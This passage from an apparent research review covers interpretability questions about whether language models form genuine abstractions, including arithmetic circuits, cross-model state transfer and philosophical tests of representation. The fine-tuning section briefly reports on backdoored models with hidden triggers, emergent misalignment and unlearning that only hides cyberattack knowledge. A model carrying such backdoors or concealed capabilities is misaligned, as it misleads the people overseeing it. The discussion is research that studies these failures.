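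The two accounts hardly conflict on the mechanism. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the approximate path is a set of rules about ranges, and the other path is a set of rules about last digits. Lindsey and colleagues themselves call these rules heuristics. Both studies also find that the model combines many partial answers instead of working from right to left and carrying. This would explain why Llama 3.1 8B could still add almost perfectly after Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed the two dimensions that seemed to record the carry.

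They differ more on how organised the rules are. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection, while the graphs for Claude contain chains in which one feature feeds the next. Some of this difference comes from the methods, because ablating groups of neurons shows which ones matter but not how they are connected. Llama also does some of its processing in sequence, since its neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often prepare information for later layers.

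Nikankin and colleagues found that about 55% of the neurons important for each arithmetic operation were also important for at least one other. The remaining 45% were important for one operation only, but this doesn't necessarily count against abstraction, because some specialisation is unavoidable when 36 + 59 and 59 – 36 have different answers. They used only bare arithmetic problems, so their results don't show whether the same neurons would work on a reference list. The evidence supports many small reusable parts, but neither study found a single general procedure for adding numbers of any length.

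### Eyes in prose, code and keyboard characters

Different languages have words for the same things, but a drawing made of text can depict something without naming it. In October 2025, a group at Anthropic reported preliminary experiments with two kinds of text-based picture. ASCII art uses keyboard characters, such as two @ signs for eyes. SVG code lists an image's shapes and their positions, so an eye might be a small black circle. The researchers removed all comments and labels that could reveal what a picture showed.

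Researchers found a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that was active on descriptions of eyes in several languages, on the @ signs in an ASCII face and on the circles for eyes in SVG code. It was active on an @ sign only if the drawing also included at least the top of a head, made of an underscore and some slashes. In SVG, the code had to include a circle for the face. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had similar features for mouths, noses, ears and other parts, and changing a shape's colour or size had little effect on them.

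The features were much less robust to changes in the order of the code. When the researchers moved one of a dog's eyes to the beginning of the SVG file, the eye feature responded less to it. In a dog drawn by a person, the nose came before the eyes in the code and activated no nose features until the researchers moved it after them. This reflects missing context as much as a failure of abstraction, because a transformer processes the file from left to right and a circle at the start could represent many things.

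Other errors are harder to justify. The eye feature also activated somewhat on one dog's ears and nose. When the researchers moved the lines of code for the mouth away from those for the eyes, the mouth feature activated most strongly on the dog's red collar, and the activation continued onto its bell. The feature may reflect a reasonable guess, since a rounded red shape near a face could well be a mouth, but it may also rely on how close the shapes are in the code. The experiments didn't separate these possibilities.

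Steering provided evidence that the model uses some of these features. The researchers chose features by their activity on ordinary sentences, then changed their strength while Sonnet 4.5 drew a face in SVG. Suppressing a "say smile" feature turned the smile into a frown, and an intermediate strength produced a straight mouth. Suppressing the feature had the same effect on an ASCII face. Strengthening a "say cat" feature added ears, whiskers and a muzzle. The model therefore has states that link a word to a shape in code, even though the word and the code share no characters.

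Features that promote a concept in the output worked better for steering than features that only respond to it in the input. The same split appeared earlier between function vectors and concept vectors. The report gives examples but no systematic count, so it shows that some features can work across media, but not how many.

### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. If the model has general concepts, this extra training could redirect them instead of building new ones. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* found that, on artificial tasks, fine-tuning rarely changed the model's underlying capabilities.

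In the second part of their November 2026 work on neurons, Shone and Dunlap turned to language models and compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Some of the fine-tuned models had backdoors, which change a model's behavior when a hidden trigger appears in the prompt, and others had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. They also examined models that had supposedly unlearned facts useful for cyberattacks, and found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

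We should expect some reuse even without abstractions, because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and usually changes them only slightly. Most neurons will therefore keep doing what they did before. The interesting claim is that the new behaviour learned in fine-tuning depends on those old functions.

Emergent misalignment is a good test of this. Researchers fine-tune a model on harmful examples from one narrow area, and it then behaves badly in unrelated conversations. If the model had only memorised the harmful answers, its behaviour should have changed only on similar questions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traced the change to particular attention heads by putting each head's fine-tuned output into the original model. Three of the five highest-ranked heads were the same in every fine-tuned model, and restoring the original contributions of the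 top five heads reduced the bad behaviour more than restoring those of random heads.

In a model with 1,000 heads, two random sets of five would share a head only about once in 40 comparisons, so chance is unlikely to explain the agreement. But some heads might rank highly after any kind of fine-tuning, so the top heads from models fine-tuned on harmless material would be a better comparison than random sets.

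Models trained to reason in writing often backtrack, abandoning one line of thought to try another. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models* found a direction in the original Llama 3.1 8B that induces backtracking in a reasoning model derived from it. The direction existed before the reasoning training, which gave it at least part of its role in backtracking.

Further training doesn't always build on the abstractions a model already has. When Vafa and colleagues trained copies of the Othello network on new tasks, the network's internal board didn't help.

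### A key from another model

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that different models end up with the same concepts. The name refers to Plato's theory that the things we see are imperfect copies of ideal forms. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) summarises the hypothesis as the claim that models with different designs, data and training goals learn surprisingly similar representations, which become more similar as the models get better at their tasks.

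Representations can be similar without being interchangeable, so *Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one language model can use another's internal state. For example, a recipient model would normally complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". The researchers take a donor model's hidden state at the word "France", convert it and substitute it for the recipient's state at "Germany". The transfer has worked if the recipient now answers "Paris".

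The conversion is

$$\hat z_B = \mu_B + s\,R\,(z_A-\mu_A)$$

Here $z_A$ is the donor's state, $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the two models' average states, $R$ is a rotation and $s$ is a single scale factor. For example, suppose the donor's state for "France" differs from its average by (2, 1). A quarter turn changes this difference to (−1, 2), and a scale factor of 3 makes it (−3, 6). If the recipient's average is (5, 5), its new state is (2, 11).

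A rotation is a natural choice because the residual stream has no preferred axes, so two models could represent the same information in rotated coordinates. McCann (2026) reports that separately trained transformers do differ by an essentially random rotation. An SAE dictionary from one model reconstructed another model's activations less accurately than a constant guess, but a rotation fitted on a single batch of activations made both dictionaries and steering vectors transferable.

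Cheng and colleagues calculated $R$ directly from fewer than 5,000 facts that both models knew. To do so, they put the donor's centred states in the columns of a matrix $\tilde Z_A$ and the recipient's in $\tilde Z_B$, then used a standard decomposition:

$$\tilde Z_B\tilde Z_A^{\top}=U\Sigma V^{\top},\qquad R=UV^{\top}$$

This gives the rotation that brings the two sets of states closest together. The fit never uses the recipient's answers, unlike the mappings discussed earlier that researchers adjust until an intervention succeeds. The researchers did choose the layers by how well the swaps worked, but they used separate facts for this, and they tested the result on subjects they had not used to fit the rotation or choose the layers.

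The experiment covered 20 pairs drawn from 12 models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, and 8,800 facts of 16 kinds, such as capitals and authors.

| State put into the recipient | Swaps that gave the donor's answer |
|---|---|
| The recipient's own state for the new subject | 55% (median) |
| The donor's state, rotated and scaled | 41% (median), 34–46% across pairs |
| Controls, including random and shuffled rotations | at most 2.2% |

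The comparison should be with the 55%, since even a model's own state often fails to change the answer. Presumably some information about Germany has already reached other positions by then. More flexible conversions rarely helped. A trained MLP network did significantly better than the rotation for one pair and worse for 11.

Two further results suggest that the models share a common structure rather than only pairwise similarities. Converting a state from model A to B and then to C was a median of 99% as accurate as converting it directly from A to C. If each rotation had relied on quirks of its own pair, the errors should have built up. Cheng and colleagues also reduced each model's states to the 256 directions in which they varied most. This kept a median of 74% of the full rotation's accuracy, with roughly 30% of swaps succeeding. A rotation in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B has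 about 8.4 million free parameters, while one in 256 dimensions has about 33,000, so the smaller map is far less able to fit chance patterns.

In 18% of cases, a donor's state helped a recipient recall a fact that it had stored but couldn't retrieve. Controls recovered at most 1.1%, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Team Uses Plato’s Key to Transfer AI Signals* (2026). Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that recall can fail because the model represents the subject poorly, even when the fact is stored. But the donor's state may instead supply part of the answer. Geva, Bastings and colleagues found that the state at a subject's last token already contains many of the subject's attributes, and a state for "France" that includes "Paris" would make any transfer easier.

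The experiment covers only the recall of facts. *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (Rouhani, 2026) tested a broader kind of transfer, though only between models of the same family. A model stores the keys and values that its attention heads compute to avoid processing earlier text again. Rouhani used a linear map to convert one model's stored keys and values into a form another model could use. In four of six pairs, the receiving model kept 73–98% of its normal accuracy, while in the other two it lost much more. A nonlinear map recovered part of that loss, which suggests that a linear map isn't always enough.

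### Do models agree because they read similar text?

The experiment in *Plato's Key* moved states in the residual stream and did not compare neurons. Two networks can arrive at the same state by different computations, so the experiment doesn't support Trask's (2026) conclusion, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*, that networks converge on the same neurons and that companies are paying billions to make nearly identical copies. It also can't establish why the states match.

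An obvious explanation is that all 12 models learned from large collections of web text that share much of the same material. If "France" and "Germany" appear in similar contexts throughout that text, the models will give them similar states, whether or not the models have converged on anything beyond the text.

Models in one family, such as Qwen 2.5, usually have more training data in common than models from different companies. Yet the median accuracy was 43% for the nine pairs within a family and 40% for the 11 pairs across families, and the best pair was GLM-4 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which come from different companies. Models evidently don't need to share a developer's data and methods to reach this accuracy. But shared training data could still be the main explanation, because different companies' datasets overlap too.

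Shared architecture could also explain the similarity between models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measured similarity with CKA, a score that compares how two models arrange the same inputs. Untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612. The paper attributes the agreement that remains after training to shared architecture and shared data statistics. These results are a good reason to distrust a high raw score, but they don't establish what produces the 0.612. Untrained networks may be alike because they all pass on the differences between words almost unchanged, and training could replace that similarity with one based on meaning. Architecture can't explain successful swaps of facts, since an untrained network has no facts to recall.

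The claim that models grow more alike as they improve is disputed. Larger models and searches over many layers can inflate similarity scores, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) corrected the scores using a null baseline made from shuffled data. The upward trend then mostly disappeared for measures of overall geometry but survived for measures of whether each input has the same nearest neighbours. For instance, two models might both place Lyon closer to Paris than Tokyo is, but differ in how much closer. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction itself can remove the trend when it is applied to the highest score across layers. They regard convergence of the overall geometry as an open question.

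*Plato's Key* bears on this dispute because it maps one model's representations to another's using a rotation with a single scale factor, which keeps all relative distances the same. Such a map should work poorly if the representations matched only in which items are neighbours. It works fairly well for the subjects of well-known facts, but this doesn't show whether the match improves with model size.

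*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) offers a more modest version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data. On this reading, similar training text is part of the explanation for the convergence. Learning from similar text is also compatible with each model having abstractions. A state for "France" that a model uses to answer many questions is just as useful to that model if another model learned the same thing from the same encyclopedia.

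Claude 3.5 Haiku has common features for English and Chinese, but this may be because it had to fit both languages into one network and probably saw many translations. To find out how much the common features depend on the training text, researchers could train one model only on English and another only on Chinese, without translations, and try the same swaps between them. If the two models still had features in common, neither reason could explain it.

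## What would make an internal structure a genuine representation

Suppose a model trained only on English and another trained only on Chinese turned out to share a state for "France". It would still be unclear whether that state stands for the country or only for a pattern in how people write about it. This question is easy to confuse with whether the structure is in the model at all and whether the model uses it. Finding a structure doesn't show that it is in the model, since a flexible enough mapping can find almost any algorithm in almost any network. An abstraction, as defined at the start, has to be in the model and in use, but it need not stand for anything it could get wrong.

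### Three tests for a "plural subject" direction

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property: the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. The criteria come from the philosophy of cognitive science, and Harding offers them as building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition.

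Imagine a model that reads "The man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. Researchers suspect that a direction in its residual stream stands for "plural subject". To test for information, they train a probe on labelled sentences and try it on new ones. If $Z$ is the subject's number (singular or plural), $h$ is the activation and $L$ is the probe's average loss in bits, then

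$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid h) \;\ge\; H(Z) - L$$

$H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about grammatical number before seeing the activation, and $H(Z\mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. If half the subjects are plural, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, so if a probe has a loss of 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about number.

A correlation alone can show that information is decodable from an internal structure, but not that the structure represents it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word.

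To test whether the model uses its information about number, researchers have to remove that information and leave everything else alone. Subtracting one probe's direction may not be enough, because later layers could read the number in some other way. Harding therefore requires an edit that makes every plausible probe for number less certain while barely changing the results of probes for other properties. In practice, researchers can only approximate this, which they do by training several probes.

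After the edit, the model's output must get worse in the expected way. If the probabilities of "is" and "are" both move to 50%, the model was using the direction for number. If the model gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, it still treats the subject as singular, and the edit has probably damaged its information about tense. The edit should also have little effect where number is irrelevant, such as before "walked", which has the same form for singular and plural subjects.

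To test for misrepresentation, researchers need a case where the model makes a mistake. Suppose the model is given "The key to the cabinets" and assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is", and the probes classify the subject as plural. The researchers then change the activation until the probes classify the subject as singular. If the model now assigns a higher probability to "is", the original activation misrepresented the subject. If the probes had classified the subject as singular from the start, the activation was correct and the error came from how later layers used it. Millière and Buckner cite a 2018 experiment of this kind, in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to find activations related to subject–verb agreement and changed them, which reduced the model's agreement errors.

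### What counts as an error

*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) defines information as whatever one can learn from the causal history of an event or object. Smoke, for example, carries information about fire. Information in this sense is always true, unlike a representation, which can be false.

It can be hard to say what an internal state represents. Suppose a direction in the model's activations is active after every plural subject and also after "The key to the cabinets", where the subject is singular but the nearest noun is plural. The direction might represent "plural subject", in which case its activation after "The key to the cabinets" is an error, or it might represent "plural subject or plural noun nearby", in which case it is correct every time. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* applies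 it to neural networks. Finding more correlations won't solve it, because both interpretations predict the same correlations.

On one influential view, a state's content depends on its function, which comes from a history of selection. A frog's fly detector exists because it helped frogs catch flies, so it makes an error when it responds to a pellet. Beckmann and Queloz endorse an argument by Mollo and Millière that training is also a form of selection. On this view, training kept the direction because it helped the model choose verbs, which depends on the subject's number.

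But training rewards a language model for predicting text, and people do write "the key to the cabinets are". If they do so 10% of the time, a model that gives "are" a probability of 10% has made no mistake by the standard of its training. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* makes the general objection that a model that predicts the next token well doesn't seem to be misrepresenting anything by its own standard. The model can still be wrong by that standard, for example if it gives "are" a probability of 60%. But the objection does suggest that its errors are primarily about text. A model trained on text that repeats a popular myth can predict that text perfectly with an internal state that is wrong about the world.

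Harding avoids the problem by letting the researcher specify the task, so that a state represents something only relative to that task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) prefers a general account. It also drops the criterion of misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain a system's successes and failures. But some experimental evidence supports tying representation to a task. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "Spanish" state in Claude Sonnet 4.5, this changed the model's answers to questions about the language but not the language it wrote in.

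### A compressed record of text

Deflationary accounts hold that internal structure is just a compressed record of which words occur together. Earlier studies found that language models arrange the months in a circle and historical years along a curve, and that linear probes can read a city's latitude and longitude. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive all of these patterns from counts of word pairs in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. Their work is the best current evidence for the deflationary view, though they don't draw that conclusion themselves.

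They start from a score for how strongly two words attract each other in text:

$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i\,P_j}$$

$P_{ij}$ is how often words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are how often each occurs overall. A score of 0 means the words occur near each other as often as expected by chance. Word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn only from these counts, assign words vectors whose dot products approximate the scores.

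Suppose each season scores 1 with itself, 0 with the seasons next to it and −1 with the opposite one. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) for spring, summer, autumn and winter have exactly these dot products. They lie on a circle in the right order, although the model was trained only on counts. The same happens for months because the score of two months depends almost entirely on the time between them. Karkada and colleagues prove that such a pattern produces sine and cosine waves, with the slowest waves largest, so the circle stands out and finer ripples appear only in further dimensions. Their predicted shapes closely matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal states of a large language model.

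Finding a calendar or map in a language model with a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the model represents anything more than how often pairs of words occur together. Word embeddings are a much harder baseline to beat here than a random network, because they contain the calendar too.

The same paper contains the best reply to the deflationary view. The researchers deleted every score between two months from the Wikipedia table and recomputed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for 25,000 words. The months, excluding "May", still formed a circle in the correct order. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and words such as "beach" occur more often near "August", so the rest of the vocabulary can determine each month's position. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

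Embeddings with as many dimensions as words would have reproduced the deleted entries as blanks. Compression filled in the blanks because an efficient summary of so many seasonal words has to record the variable behind them, the time of year. Compression can therefore make a record of text statistics contain something invariant. This doesn't show that a model uses this invariant, but Karkada and colleagues cite several studies in which language models compute with such shapes.

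The deflationary view, unlike its rivals, predicts that researchers can work out a model's internal geometry from simple counts, without examining the model's internals. This prediction has held up well for time and place, but less well for context. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the model's representations of the months form a more circular arrangement from layer to layer, and the theory doesn't yet explain this.

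The Othello network is harder to explain this way, since a disc's current colour can depend on a long sequence of moves. One could still call the board a more complicated statistic of the move lists, but in that broad sense everything a network learns from data is a statistic, and the view no longer makes specific predictions.

### Degrees of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz treat understanding as grasping connections and distinguish three forms of it. A model has conceptual understanding if one feature unites different descriptions of the same thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does. It understands the state of the world if it connects features into facts and can update them, as the Othello network does with its board. It has principled understanding if a compact circuit replaces many memorised cases, as in modular addition.

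Sceptics have a good argument that correlation alone doesn't make an internal state represent anything. Any model that compresses its data efficiently will have states that correlate with whatever produced the data. A trained classifier could find the jet stream in a climate simulation, for example, although no variable in the program stands for it and nobody would say that the program understands jet streams. The states that classifiers use to reconstruct the board in a network trained on Othello moves may likewise only correlate with the board.

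Beckmann and Queloz offer three replies. Linear probes can read the board from the network's activations, so the network stores it in a simple format. The directions for neighbouring squares are close together, as the squares are on the board. Changing the internal board also changes the moves the network predicts.

The spatial arrangement is the weakest of these, as Li and colleagues partly acknowledge. They saw a fainter version of it in probes trained on random projections of the moves, and nobody has shown that the network uses it. The causal evidence isn't decisive alone either, because changing the simulated wind would also change the simulated weather. But moving a jet stream would take coordinated changes to wind values over a large part of the simulated globe, chosen by someone who already knows what a jet stream is, whereas adding one vector per layer changes a disc in the Othello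 network. A simple format and a causal effect together make a much better case for a genuine representation than either does separately.

If this account is right, a network should become simpler when a rule replaces memorised cases. There would be no reason to expect a sudden simplification if the network were only accumulating a record of word patterns. Beckmann and Queloz cite measurements of such a drop in complexity during grokking. They also expect understanding to be patchy, which fits the Othello network's apparent use of simpler cues late in the game. Evidence of understanding in one situation is therefore only weak evidence of understanding in another.

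### Storage that works like a variable

Millière and Buckner argue that the induction circuit does something similar to a program that stores a value under a name, so that later instructions can use whatever value is there. The circuit's first head writes the previous token into a particular subspace of the residual stream, and the induction head reads from that subspace, whatever the token is. As in the program, storing the value and using it are separate steps.

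What stays the same from text to text is the job of the subspace, not the value in it. (The symbolic heads in Llama3-70B go further, because they write down the role itself.)

If the subspace works like a variable, researchers should be able to write any token into it, including one that appears nowhere in the text, and the induction head should treat that token as the previous one. A table of familiar word pairs would fail this test. Induction heads work on random sequences, which already supports the comparison. But the comparison has limits, because subspaces in a crowded residual stream may overlap and interfere with each other, unlike variables in a program. Millière and Buckner say only that the subspace works "rather like" a variable.

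### Computation that leaves no feature behind

According to the strong feature hypothesis, every variable in a network's computation is a direction with its own clear meaning, so a long enough list of features would describe the network completely. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith accepts that many such features exist but doubts that they account for the whole computation.

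Some variables may have a clear function but no meaning visible in the text. For example, a program may need a counter to track how often it has repeated a step, even though the counter corresponds to nothing in the input or output. A researcher who looked only at the texts that activate such a variable would probably call it uninterpretable.

Other knowledge may not be stored in any state. A chess player could look up a stored rule for how knights move, but would then need some way of applying it. If that were another stored rule, the problem would repeat, so at some point the system must behave correctly without consulting a rule. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Smith calls such knowledge tacit. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer a move because it searched through many continuations, without any state that contains the reasons. This example applies only partly to language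 models, because AlphaZero's search is a separate procedure that runs around its network.

A feature's meaning may also depend on the circuit that uses it. In small Pythia models, Smith found SAE features that marked nouns as singular or plural in one circuit, although the texts that activated them most suggested a narrower meaning. Researchers could easily give the hypothetical "plural subject" direction two different labels, depending on whether they studied the texts that activate it most or its effect on verbs.

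If the strong hypothesis is true, larger dictionaries should explain more and more of a model's behaviour, and eventually all of it, whereas some will always remain unexplained if Smith is right. To decide between these views, a dictionary would need to predict the effects of interventions on new inputs as well as achieve low reconstruction error. Even a persistent failure would be ambiguous because, as a comment on the post points out, current methods may be unable to distinguish a model without such features from one whose features people can't interpret.

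Smith later wrote that the title should have said the hypothesis *is* wrong. The arguments support the slightly weaker conclusion that a computation need not break down into a list of features. How much of a real language model's computation doesn't break down this way remains an empirical question.

### One computation, several descriptions

Researchers can agree that a structure is real and still disagree about its parts. *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability* describes a hypothetical network that has to recognise blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes. Researchers test it on twenty examples, and the results can fit three descriptions: the network uses two properties, colour and shape; it has four features, one for each kind of object; or it has memorised twenty items.

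An intervention can distinguish a network that represents colour as a separate property from one that has four unrelated object features. Researchers could subtract the state for a blue egg from the state for a red egg and add the result to the state for a blue cube. The first network should then output "red cube", but there is no reason to expect this of the second. According to the post, the coarser descriptions are still useful, much as a programmer may test one example of each kind without knowing the program's variables. However, they may fail on objects of a new kind.

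The circle of months raises the same issue. An SAE might describe it with twelve directions, one per month. Calling it a circle is a stronger claim, because it implies that "four months later" is a turn of 120 degrees from any starting month, and that a point between January and February also means something. The neuron studies would describe the same states by the neurons that write them. In AXRP's *41* (2025), a podcast interview, Lee Sharkey discusses another approach, which divides up the weights instead of the activations and looks for the parts that give the shortest description of the network's mechanisms.

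In the modular addition network, researchers have explained the MLP layer in three ways. Nanda and colleagues first showed, by checking every possible input, that it was well described as multiplying sines and cosines, but they didn't explain how. One of the researchers later suggested that it approximates two squares and subtracts them, since

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4}$$

The same post describes further work that found the layer instead approximates an integral of trigonometric functions, which equals the right value.

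The first explanation describes what the layer computes, so it is compatible with either of the others. The second and third are competing accounts of how the layer computes it, and the evidence favours the third. Several descriptions can be correct together if they address different questions, but the choice between descriptions isn't always a matter of preference.

The best description also depends on what the network has learned. For modular addition, a list of all the sums would be accurate but would miss the rule. Celebrities' birth dates follow no rule, so a list may be the right description.
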